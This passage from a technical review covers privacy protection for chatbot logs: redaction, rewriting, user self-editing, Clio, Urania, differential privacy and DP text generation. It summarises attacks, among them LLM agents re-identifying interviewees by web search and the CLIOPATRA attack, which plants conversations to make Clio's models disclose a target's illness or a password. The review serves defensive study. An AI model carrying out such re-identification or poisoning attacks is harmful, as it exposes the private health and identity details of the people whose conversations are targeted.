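| NER masking and paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Redaction of learned phrases | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The averages include some weak attackers, one of which identified only 11% of the subjects even when no defence was applied. A real attacker would choose a good model, so the last column is a better measure of the risk. Kimi K3 still identified more than half of the subjects under every defence in the table.

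"Learned phrases" are those picked out as identifying by Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model that can run on a single good graphics card. To train it, Wen and Li first gave GPT-5.4-mini the interviews and the attackers' search queries, search results and some of their reasoning, and had it mark the phrases that had revealed people's identities. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B to find such phrases from the interview alone.

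Training made the small model, Qwen, more precise. The share of its marked text that overlapped with GPT-5.4-mini's choices rose from 20% to 77%, but Qwen still found only about half of what GPT-5.4-mini had marked.

Wen and Li kept the 143 test interviews out of training, but they used the same attacking systems in training and testing. The model had learned from those systems' searches, so it might do worse against a new one. It also changed about six times as much text as NER masking did, which probably accounts for some of its advantage.

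The two rows for learned phrases are comparable because the same model chose the phrases in both. Redacting them cut the average to 35.1%, while rewording them cut it only to 48.4%. Rewording a phrase usually keeps the fact it states. Searching for "I moved our wards off paper prescriptions" or "I led our hospital's switch to electronic prescribing" would turn up the same talk.

The paraphrase after NER masking was also very light, changing 1.5% of the characters. A full rewrite of each interview might protect people better, but Wen and Li didn't test one.

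False details gave the lowest average while changing less than 1% of the text. They stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews, but at least one attacker succeeded on the other 99 (69%). Wen and Li also gave the rewriting model a list of the true facts about each person, which a custodian wouldn't have, so the model only had to find and replace those facts in the interview.

Even then, it sometimes changed a fact in one passage but missed a hint at the same fact in another. Some attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors, and kept the candidate who fitted everything else. A few false details may therefore not prevent identification when many true ones remain.

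### Rewriting prompts before they are sent

Grötzner and Tippe, in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, designed a gateway for firms whose staff use outside chatbots. A model inside the firm reads each prompt and follows written rules, which draw on the GDPR and German trade-secret law. It works through four steps in order:

1. Remove sensitive details that the request doesn't need.
2. Replace names and confidential terms with consistent false ones.
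3. Make other details more general, for example by changing "University of Oxford" to "a leading UK university".
4. Redact a detail if fewer than five real people would still fit the description.

The first step is sensible, and most other tools lack it. Marta's request for day shifts doesn't depend on where she works, so the gateway could drop Lowestoft without any loss. The limit of five people is weaker than it sounds, because the model estimates the number from general knowledge instead of counting from a register. The rules also allow a prompt to keep an illness or other sensitive fact, as long as nobody can tell whose it is.

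On 127 test prompts, the gateway neutralised 90% of the trade secrets that a reader could infer only from context, compared with 3% for Presidio. For directly stated personal details, the gateway neutralised 100% and Presidio 53%. Presidio was not designed to find project names, so the comparison on trade secrets is rather unfair.

Grötzner and Tippe judged success by having Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human expert look for remaining sensitive information. Gemini had also done the rewriting, so it might miss the same information when checking, though the human checks reduce this risk. They did not try to identify the writers with a search engine.

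The gateway's failures to hide personal data occurred in long requests for career advice. In one, the user asked about a niche subject and mentioned a published paper on it. The gateway left the paper in because the question depended on it. Two experts disagreed about whether another prompt, from a doctoral student in industrial cybersecurity in Germany, described one person or more than five. Wen and Li's results suggest that an attacker who uses search would do well on this sort of text.

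### Whether users can do it themselves

*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 240 adults in the US could recognize and hide personal traits that a language model can infer from text. Each person read four short invented comments and judged which of eight traits, such as age, occupation and birthplace, a model could infer. The researchers then revealed the answer and asked the person to rewrite the comment to hide the trait.

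In 48% of cases, people recognised the trait that a model could infer, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. How often they used chatbots made no measurable difference.

Their rewrites stopped the inference in 28% of cases. ChatGPT, given the same simple instruction, stopped it in 50%. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in prompts, stopped it in 24% when it used placeholders and 12% when it used more general terms. These two figures cover only the 78% of comments in which Rescriber found something to change.

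Wang and colleagues also sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Some rewrites used more than one.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites that used it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| More general terms | 19% | 67% |
| Vagueness | 11% | 71% |
| False or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The success rates are higher than 28% because the researchers picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. The rates are therefore useful mainly for ranking the strategies, and even the ranking is uncertain for the last two, which appeared in 14 and 12 rewrites. The most popular strategy, rewording, was the least effective.

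One comment said that people respected the writer more for "driving them around", and a model inferred that the writer drove a taxi. A participant changed the phrase to giving people rides, which kept the same clue. Another comment mentioned shakshuka, and the model inferred that the writer was born in Jerusalem. Calling it a tomato and egg dish prevented the inference.

Replacing details with more general terms fails when the new terms are still too specific. In a comment about the ghost of an executed monarch, ChatGPT changed the Residenz in Munich to "a famous palace", and the model could still work out the city. A participant who wrote instead about the ghost of a man at a local spot prevented the model from working it out.

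People might do better with their own messages, since they would know which facts about themselves were true and would care more about the result. But the participants had a large advantage over ordinary users because the researchers told them which trait to hide. Someone typing a question to a chatbot gets no such warning and cannot check whether a rewrite worked. A tool that showed users the likely inferences, as the first step of an attacker-guided loop does, would at least give them that information.

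### Lost meaning and false facts

Rewriting can distort a message's meaning even when the result reads well. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a blogger mentions an article on "human stupidity", and the rewritten post describes a piece about "human behavior patterns". The new wording keeps the general subject but loses the blogger's opinion. A researcher studying attitudes in a rewritten collection would partly be studying how the model rewrites text.

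Rewriting a prompt does more harm when the answer relies closely on the hidden detail. Grötzner and Tippe had people compare the chatbot's answers to the original prompts with its answers to the rewritten ones. The table shows how often the rewriting destroyed information that the chatbot needed.

| Prompts | Number | Gateway | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public prompts | 75 | 16% | 17% |
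| Invented prompts full of personal and company details | 25 | 28% | 16% |
| Long and difficult prompts | 27 | 15% | 41% |
| All | 127 | 18% | 22% |

The gateway's worst results came from technical questions. One user asked about an error code in a photo program, and the gateway replaced the program's name with an invented one. The chatbot couldn't interpret the code without the real name, so it gave general advice. Presidio did worse on the long prompts, where its placeholders left too many gaps.

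False details are riskier than missing ones because readers can't tell that they are false. A researcher who sees a placeholder knows that the detail is unknown, but could mistake a substituted "Derby" for the real town. If a custodian changed towns and occupations throughout a collection, any count of who asks about what would be wrong unless the custodian had deliberately preserved those proportions. Wen and Li warn that the small share of characters changed understates this damage.

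### Blame for the wrong person

A false description may also fit a real person. If the software changes Marta's details to those of a lab worker in Derby with a young son, such a person may well exist, and an attacker could confidently mistake them for Marta. Wen and Li argue that sending an attacker to an unrelated person only moves the harm, and that researchers should count wrong identifications when they test a defence. Their own comparison of the defences counts only correct identifications.

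A method like AAST can cause the same problem by deliberately making one person's writing style resemble other people's. Ma and colleagues accept that this could lead an attacker to a neighbouring user, and they recommend extra safeguards when the group of users is small or sensitive. In a forum of 20 people, for example, disguising one member could throw suspicion on another. Abstraction avoids most of this danger because a general term such as "a hospital" doesn't implicate any particular person.

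### The rewriting model sees everything

A rewriting model needs the original message as input, so whoever runs the model may be able to see it. This is not a new risk for a custodian that already holds the logs and runs the model on its own machines. But a user who wants to hide something from a chatbot company defeats the purpose by sending the raw message to another company first. The model needs to run on the user's own device or on a service the user has good reason to trust.

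Small models can already change the style of a message. The Llama model that Khan and colleagues used for this has three billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Deciding which facts identify someone is harder. Grötzner and Tippe tried three small Google models on an ordinary graphics card. When a prompt only implied health or other sensitive information, the models' judgements agreed with a human expert's no better than chance. The researchers therefore used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model that Google runs, as a stand-in for a trusted local one.

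Those small models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. Wen and Li's results with Qwen also suggest that a small model can learn part of the task from examples of successful attacks. But the gateway's published results are for a system that a firm could not yet have run privately on ordinary hardware.

Even with Gemini, the gateway took an average of 14 seconds per prompt, or 23 seconds for difficult ones, and cost about two cents per prompt. Presidio took 0.03 seconds. Two cents is affordable for one sensitive message, but rewriting 20 million prompts would cost about $400,000.

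## Differential privacy for statistics and summaries of conversations

A custodian can release only facts about a whole collection of conversations, such as how many people asked for help with a landlord, instead of releasing the conversations in redacted or rewritten form. These facts are enough for many researchers, and they give an attacker no individual messages to search or compare.

Totals can still reveal personal information. Suppose a chatbot company publishes that 41 users in Lowestoft asked about antidepressants in May. Marta then deletes her account, and the company corrects the figure to 40. A colleague who knows that only Marta's account was deleted can work out that she had asked about antidepressants.

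Output-side differential privacy (DP) guards against this by adding random noise to what the company releases, so the colleague can't tell whether the figure changed because of Marta or the noise.

### The definition

DP compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a release. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible releases,

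Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Suppose D contains Marta's record and D′ doesn't. Including or leaving out her record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ (delta). A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

The table shows what this means when δ is zero. The last column shows the most that the release could raise the estimate of someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Marta's record is in the data.

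| ε | e^ε | A 50% suspicion could rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker will usually learn less. But a limit of 99.995% is hardly a guarantee.

The parameter δ allows for rare failures. A company that picked one conversation at random from a million and published it in full would satisfy the definition with a δ of one in a million. A sensible δ is therefore much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

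### A noisy count

For a count, the usual method is to add Laplace noise, a random number that is most often close to zero. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is

standard deviation = √2 × k ÷ ε

where k is the most that one protected unit can change the count. If each user contributes one conversation and ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4.

| True count | Most one user can add | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise as a share of the count |
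|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | 471% |

The noise hardly alters a count of 1,000 but is large relative to a count of 3, which would come out as a different whole number about 61% of the time after rounding. DP therefore works well for common topics and badly for rare ones, where people are also easiest to identify.

The lower two rows apply when a user may contribute up to ten conversations and the company wants to protect all ten. The noise then has to be ten times larger, and the company has to enforce the limit by ignoring any further conversations from the same account.

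### One conversation or one person

The unit of privacy is whatever the definition counts as one record, such as a conversation or everything from one user. The choice of unit matters as much as ε.

Suppose a company protects each conversation with an ε of 1 and a δ of zero, and Marta has 50 conversations in the data. Removing one conversation can change the probability of a release by up to a factor of e, so removing all 50 can change it by up to a factor of e⁵⁰. Her ε is therefore 50, which guarantees practically nothing. If all 50 conversations were about cornets, they would add 50 to the count of cornet conversations, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 couldn't hide that.

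The guarantee is weaker when δ is above zero. If δ is one in a million for each conversation, the standard formula gives an ε of 50 and a δ above 1 for all 50 conversations together, which provides no privacy guarantee.

The ε values of separate releases also add up. Two releases from the same records, each with an ε of 1, have a combined ε of 2. If a company publishes a report on each month's conversations, each conversation appears in only one report, so its ε stays at 1. But someone who uses the chatbot every month appears in all twelve reports, so that person's ε reaches at least 12 by the end of the year.

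Processing a differentially private release does not weaken its privacy guarantee, provided the processing does not go back to the original records. A language model can therefore turn the noisy figures into readable text under the same guarantee.

### Clio's four safeguards

Anthropic chose a different approach for Clio, the system it uses to study what people do with its chatbot, Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain that formal guarantees such as DP are difficult to apply to a system that produces rich descriptions in text. Clio relies on four safeguards instead:

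1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again leaving out private details.
4. A model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still seems to contain private information.

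Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include, for example, details that could identify a business with 15 staff. They audited a Clio run on 5,000 Claude conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Clio also assigned 94% of about 19,500 synthetic conversations to the right category, and a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The safeguards apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. For safety investigations, the company turns off the minimum sizes and the final check, and a few authorised staff can link the results to accounts.

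The audit is good evidence about ordinary conversations, but it didn't test what happens when someone tries to defeat the safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that private details could survive several stages if the stages fail in the same way. Such shared failures are quite likely, since three of the four stages depend on a language model's judgement of what is private.

### Summaries that quote people

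*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how easily cluster summaries repeat private details. In the test, a researcher plants unique strings called canaries, such as invented email addresses, in the data. If a canary appears in a published summary, the system has leaked it.

Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations, planted canaries at a rate of 60%, and sorted the conversations into 54 clusters. Software then summarised each cluster by quoting example conversations. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted copies (3%) appeared in a summary, but they came from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, so even this low leak rate is enough to expose somebody in nearly every cluster.

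Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used pattern matching to redact the summaries. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

Neither result is surprising, because a summary that quotes people will repeat what they wrote, as Mehta accepts, and the redaction rules included patterns for the canaries themselves. Mehta didn't test the two defences separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much the minimum size helped. Clio writes descriptions in its own words, so these leak rates don't apply to it. The test is more useful as a warning to companies that want to include real examples in their reports.

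### An attack on a copy of Clio

A minimum cluster size protects privacy only if the conversations in a cluster come from different people who aren't working together. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack in which someone adds conversations designed to join the target's cluster and make Clio's models reveal the target's illness in the cluster's description. If the attack works, the cluster looks large enough to publish, even though only one conversation in it comes from a real patient.

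The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's system. They wrote 100 synthetic medical conversations, placed each one among 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, and attacked it. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same facts but none of Clio's output, guessed the right disease 22% of the time.

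The table shows results for copies of Clio that ran on four families of models. In the first two results columns, the attacker always guesses, using Sonnet's guess if the summaries don't help. In the last two, the attacker answers only when a summary clearly matches the target.

| Models in Clio | Right, using text search | Right, using a language model | Answered when free to abstain | Share of those answers that were right |
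|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

Annamalai and colleagues say in their summary that the attack can extract the medical history from up to 65% of conversations with nearly 100% precision. That figure is for Qwen models, which Anthropic doesn't use and which Clio's instructions weren't designed for. The figure for Claude is 17%, which is still a serious failure because all 17 of those answers were right.

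The attack became less effective as the dataset grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack extracted the disease from 26% of the conversations when there were 1,000 other conversations, 8% when there were 10,000, and 2% when there were 100,000. The answers remained 100% correct.

The researchers ran Clio's final privacy check separately on 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. Tools that mask only direct identifiers also miss this kind of disclosure.

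The attack also worked on passwords for software services. The researchers wrote 100 requests to build an app, each containing such a password and an instruction to keep it exactly as written. The attacker recovered 56 of the passwords. Few real users would include that instruction, so the test shows that the attack can extract exact strings, but not how often it would do so on real conversations.

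### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. They write that the company acknowledged the overall risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and described defences it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio.

The question of access has since become more important. Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In a pilot described in August (Anthropic, 2026), three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The groups never saw the conversations, but they received cluster descriptions, which Anthropic also published.

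Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from these descriptions and couldn't. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

The appendix also considers an attack using planted conversations, which it calls possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes the dates a study covers only after it ends, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant the conversations. They would then have to be selected by random sampling, form a tight cluster, and get past automated and human review.

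Sampling is probably the strongest of these defences. Suppose people had 100 million conversations with Claude during a study, and Anthropic sampled 250,000 of them. Marta's conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of being in the sample. An attacker who wanted 50 planted conversations in the sample would need to write about 20,000, and Marta's would most likely not be there.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover this attack. An outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could learn a study's design in advance, and criminals already run large numbers of automated accounts. Annamalai and colleagues also made a disguised version of the attack, intended to get past human reviewers. With Claude models, it worked about as often as the original. They measured whether its summaries still showed the target's age, gender or symptoms, but didn't test the summaries on reviewers.

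Anthropic is probably right that the attack is a poor way to target a particular person in a large study. But that protection comes mostly from the sampling and from keeping the dates secret, and much less from the safeguards meant to make the summaries safe. A small study, or one that covers most of the conversations on a narrow subject, would have much less of this protection.

The appendix mentions another weakness, which readers can exploit without planting conversations. If Anthropic hides a small category but publishes the others, readers can sometimes work out the missing figure. For example, if 70 conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must show high. Anthropic treats this as harmful only if it exposes an identifiable person or organisation. DP would add noise to all the figures, so readers could not be certain of the missing one.

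### How Urania works

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system at Google that produces summaries like Clio's with a DP guarantee. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack on Clio. Urania processes a collection as follows:

1. **Embedding.** A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence, and Urania computes an embedding of that sentence.
2. **Private clustering.** A DP algorithm adds noise while it looks for the centres of groups of similar conversations. Each conversation then joins the group with the nearest centre.
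3. **Size check.** Urania adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is too small.
4. **Private selection of keywords.** A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
5. **Writing.** A language model writes a title and description for each group from those keywords alone.

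The list of keywords needs protection too, because a rare word on the list could reveal that somebody had used it. In the private versions, a word is listed only if its noisy count across all conversations is high enough, so "music" would probably qualify but "cornet" might not.

The last step is the main difference from Clio. The model that writes the description isn't given conversations or summaries of them, so a planted instruction can't make it repeat a patient's story. It may make mistakes, but it can reveal only what the noisy keywords and counts already contain.

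An attacker can't break the differential privacy guarantee by planting conversations, because the definition covers every possible pair of datasets that differ by one record, including pairs in which the attacker wrote all the other records.

### What Urania's privacy costs

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared its summaries with those from a simplified, non-private version of Clio. The unit of privacy was one conversation. The total ε in the table includes 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the keyword list. Topic overlap is the share of topics in the non-private summaries that also appear in Urania's.

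| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topic overlap | Urania's summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 91% | – |

Urania finds most of the topics only when the privacy guarantee is very weak. At a total ε of 5, which Liu and colleagues call high privacy, it misses 92% of them. The number of groups falls from about 3,700 to 300 because the noise puts many of the centres where there are few or no conversations.

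The last column shows that a language model, comparing summaries of the same conversations, chose Urania's more often than the non-private ones at every setting. But when it scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The non-private summary was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers suspect that human judges would notice this loss of detail more than the model did.

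### Attacks on Urania

Liu and colleagues also tested whether summaries reveal that a particular conversation was in the data. They made 100 synthetic conversations, one of them about a sensitive health matter, and ran each system 200 times, leaving the sensitive conversation out of half the runs. They then used a detector to try to identify from the summaries which runs had included that conversation.

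The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random run with the conversation than to a random run without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The reported AUC was 0.53 for Urania, at an ε of 21, and 0.58 for the non-private system.

This is weak evidence that Urania is safer. With 200 runs, an AUC typically varies by about 0.04 by chance, so the two systems may not really differ. The detector was also simple, and it barely worked even on the system without DP.

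CLIOPATRA is a better test because it is known to work on Clio. Annamalai and colleagues tried it on Urania with the diseases as the keyword list, which is about the worst choice for privacy. The table shows how often the attacker was right when allowed to abstain.

| Models | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| Llama | 35% | 58% | 100% |
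| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

Noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a summary, so the attacker could no longer trust the summaries. Even an ε of 25 helped considerably, although the formal guarantee at that level is practically meaningless. The researchers chose such high values to allow a comparison with Clio's final check, and warn that these values would probably be inadequate in practice. They did not test Urania at an ε of 5 or below, where the guarantee is stronger but the summaries miss most topics.

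### Newer systems

Most of Urania's loss of quality comes from clustering, so some of its developers have tried to avoid clustering. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) starts with keywords instead. A language model picks keywords for each document, and the system keeps those whose noisy counts are high enough. A model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords and sorts the documents into them. The system can repeat this within each topic to find narrower ones.

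This method degrades more gently than Urania. If the noise is so strong that no keywords remain, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. These may be too broad, but they still make sense, whereas Urania produces a nearly random grouping.

Cohen and colleagues compared CALLIOPE and Urania at ε values of 0.1, 1 and 10. CALLIOPE did much better when a model had to match documents to the right topic description, and the two were about equal when a model had to spot the odd document out in a group. Human raters preferred CALLIOPE's topics overall. The test conditions slightly favoured Urania, since it could use twice the stated ε.

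The improvement may not carry over fully to chatbot logs. The six test collections contained bank queries, commands, film reviews, tweets and news articles, most of them much shorter or more uniform than chatbot conversations. CALLIOPE also costs more than Urania, about $175 compared with $40 for a collection of over a million short texts. CALLIOPE's guarantee still covers only one document, and Cohen and colleagues leave tests of protection for a whole person to future work.

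*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) replaces clusters with small units of meaning that a DP procedure selects, and the model may write only about those units. *SHIP* (2026) compares its method with five others that offer strict DP guarantees, including a version of Urania.

### Urania in use at Google

Google has used Urania on real conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses ...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a Google team studied how people make and edit images with the company's Gemini chatbot. They sorted 2.1 million conversations from 90 days in early 2026 into about 800 clusters, with titles such as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing". The team did not look at users' images or read individual prompts.

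The unit of privacy is one conversation, and the total ε for all the published statistics is at most 0.04, with a δ of zero. This is far stricter than any setting in the original tests. Even a user with 50 conversations in the data would have an ε of at most 2.

Random sampling probably explains part of this. An observer who doesn't know whether Marta's conversation was in the sample learns less about it from the results. If an analysis has an ε of 1 for the conversations it uses, and each conversation has a 2% chance of being used, the ε for the full collection is

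ln(1 + 0.02 × (e¹ − 1)) ≈ 0.03.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues don't say what share of conversations they sampled. The large number of conversations would also have helped, since the same amount of noise distorts a bigger count less.

The results are broad but useful. They show, for instance, that nearly 80% of the conversations about social media trends involved pictures of people. The noise was too strong for precise comparisons of how wordy prompts were in different categories. The study did not compare the clusters with a non-private version, so it doesn't show how many topics Urania missed at this setting.

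### What the guarantee covers

Differential privacy limits how much a release can reveal about one unit, either a conversation or a person. Unlike redaction, it guarantees this limit whatever else an attacker knows, even when better models and new public records appear.

The guarantee covers only the release. Google still has the original conversations, and a language model reads each one to produce the summaries. Liu and colleagues point out that Urania does not address the risks of collecting so much data in one place or of sending it to another company's model. A thief or a dishonest employee could still get the logs, and a court could order their disclosure. OpenAI, for example, could still have to give 20 million conversations to the publishers suing it, even if it published DP statistics.

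People mentioned in other people's conversations may get less protection than the stated ε suggests. Suppose four pharmacists each complain to a chatbot about their manager, Paul Reeve. If differential privacy is applied per user with an ε of 1, each pharmacist's privacy loss is limited to 1. But facts about Paul appear in four users' data, so the limit for him is 4.

DP also doesn't stop anyone from applying a general pattern to an individual. A company might publish that people who work nights often ask about sleeping pills. An insurer could then assume that Marta, who works nights, takes them and charge her more, whether or not she has ever used the chatbot. DP would still have worked as intended, because the pattern would be almost the same without her conversations and the release reveals hardly anything about her in particular.

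Preventing all such inferences would mean publishing nothing useful, since the purpose of the research is to find patterns. Under Anthropic's threat model, these inferences aren't privacy harms either, unless the group is so small that membership exposes someone. Rules on discrimination cover an insurer's use of them, however the insurer found the pattern.

A noisy table or a cluster title also can't help someone who needs to read conversations, for example to find out why a chatbot gives bad medical advice. That person needs realistic text, which requires applying DP to the text itself.

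## Differentially private rewriting and synthetic conversations

There are two main ways to apply differential privacy (DP) to text. Noisy rewriting adds randomness to each message before it leaves the user. Synthetic generation pools many users' conversations and produces artificial ones under one overall privacy guarantee. Only synthetic generation is output-side DP, because noisy rewriting changes the input and never combines people's data.

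Noisy rewriting is attractive because users don't have to trust the company that receives their messages. But it has to hide each message among all the others the user might have sent, which takes far more noise than hiding one person among thousands.

### Replacing words at random

The simplest noisy rewriting changes one word at a time. An early method, Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations (CMP), adds random noise to each word's embedding and outputs the word whose embedding is nearest to the result. "I work nights as a pharmacist in Lowestoft" might become "I study evenings as a dentist in Norwich". Another method, SanText, picks each replacement at random from a list, with similar words more likely to be chosen.

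Both methods use a relaxed form of DP. If w and w′ are two words the user might have written, and z is the word that comes out, then

Pr[w becomes z] ≤ e^(ε × d(w, w′)) × Pr[w′ becomes z]

where d is the distance between the two words' embeddings. The output therefore hides whether Marta wrote "pharmacist" or "dentist" much better than whether she wrote "pharmacist" or "cornet".

The guarantee covers one word, and the ε values of the words in a text add up. The median WildChat conversation in PromptAnonBench has 45 words, so with an ε of 3 per word, the total is

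3 × 45 = 135.

Even for words only one unit apart, the bound is e¹³⁵, or about 4 × 10⁵⁸, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. To bring the total ε down to 1, each word could have an ε of only 0.02, and the output would be close to a random list of words.

### Sampling a noisy paraphrase

DP-Prompt, which Saiteja Utpala and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a language model to paraphrase the whole text instead. The results are more fluent because the model chooses each word to fit the ones before it.

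A language model normally gives every word in its vocabulary a score and then picks one at random, favouring high scores. DP-Prompt first clips the scores to a fixed range of width b, then divides them by a temperature, τ. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. No word can then be more than e^(b/τ) times as likely as another, so the ε for each word is at most 2b/τ.

This formula shows why a small ε is unattainable. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 words and one particular word needs a 50% chance of being chosen. It must be about 50,000 times as likely as each of the others, so b/τ has to be about 10.8 and the ε per word about 21.6. Over 45 words, the total ε is roughly 970. Any real protection therefore comes from the paraphrasing itself, as it does in rewriting without a formal guarantee.

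### Undoing the noise

Because the formal guarantees are so weak, experiments are a better guide to how much noisy rewriting protects people. TEM, a noisy rewriting tool, did little to stop the attacker in RAT-Bench.

In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could reverse the noise. They applied four word-replacement methods to Yelp reviews, mental health posts and emails from Enron. The attacker knew the method and its ε, and had three similar texts in both original and noisy form. The researchers put these examples in a prompt and asked a model to restore each noisy text.

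In one Enron email, the writer mentions Karen, a weekend in Bolinas, and dinner with David and Nina. CMP with an ε of 20 per word left all those names in place, so there was little to restore. With an ε of 1, CMP's output began "tabloid collingwood mules", and GPT-4o mini turned it into a passage about football fans and a prosciutto party.

Meisenbacher and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify each text's author. The table shows its F1 score out of 100 on noisy texts before and after GPT-4o mini restored them. Diffractor is short for 1-Diffractor, a faster word-replacement method.

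| Texts and method | ε per word | Classifier trained on | Noisy text | Restored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, CMP | 1 | Original text | 20.2 | 11.3 |
| Yelp, CMP | 1 | Text with the same treatment | 73.5 | 25.6 |
| Yelp, Diffractor | 0.1 | Original text | 46.9 | 59.1 |
| Enron, Diffractor | 0.1 | Original text | 8.7 | 29.2 |
| Enron, Diffractor | 0.1 | Text with the same treatment | 26.6 | 24.5 |

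On the original texts, the classifier scored 95.0 for Yelp and 38.0 for Enron. Always guessing the most frequent author would score about 17 for Yelp and 8 for Enron.

Restoring the emails helped a classifier trained on ordinary emails, probably because the noisy versions looked nothing like its training data. An attacker who trains on noisy text doesn't have this problem and can learn whatever traces of the author the noise leaves. In the Yelp reviews, the language model seems to have removed many of those traces while making the text coherent.

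Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend using the attack as a defence. A custodian would add strong noise to the text, have a language model tidy up the result, and release only that version. In principle this keeps the DP guarantee, because the model works from text that is already noisy. The rewriting also hides the original's length, which one-for-one word replacement reveals.

In the experiments, the three examples in the prompt were real texts from the same collection, so a custodian would need to take examples from elsewhere to keep the guarantee for everyone. The tidied text was also of little use. A classifier trained on the CMP reviews at an ε of 1 was no better at predicting whether a review was positive than always answering "positive", both before and after tidying. On the mental health posts, the score for identifying the writer's problem was 72 with the original text,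 63 with the noisy text and 54 with the tidied text.

Noisy rewriting would also make a chatbot less useful, because it would be answering a message the user didn't write.

### Fine-tuning a model on many conversations

Synthetic generation starts from the real conversations, so users have to trust whoever runs it. The most established method is private fine-tuning, which further trains an existing language model on the conversations while limiting the influence of each one:

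1. The software gives each conversation a short label, such as its topic, so that the model can later write conversations on request.
2. For a batch of conversations, it calculates how each one would change the model.
3. It shrinks any change that is larger than a set limit.
4. It adds up the changes, adds random noise, and updates the model.
5. After many batches, the model writes new conversations from the labels.

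The noise in each update hides whether any particular conversation was in the batch. The company can generate as much text as it likes without increasing ε, because the model already satisfies the guarantee.

### Private prediction

Private prediction leaves the model unchanged and adds the privacy protection as the model generates text. Many copies of the model each receive a different set of private examples and a request to write something similar. Each copy scores every possible next word. The software clips the scores, adds them up, and samples one word, which every copy adds to its text before scoring the next.

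Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, explain that the sampling already supplies the randomness DP needs, so no extra noise is necessary. If clipping keeps each score between −c and c, the temperature is τ, and the model writes T words, then

ρ = (T ÷ 2) × (c ÷ τ)²

ε = ρ + √(4ρ × ln(1/δ)).

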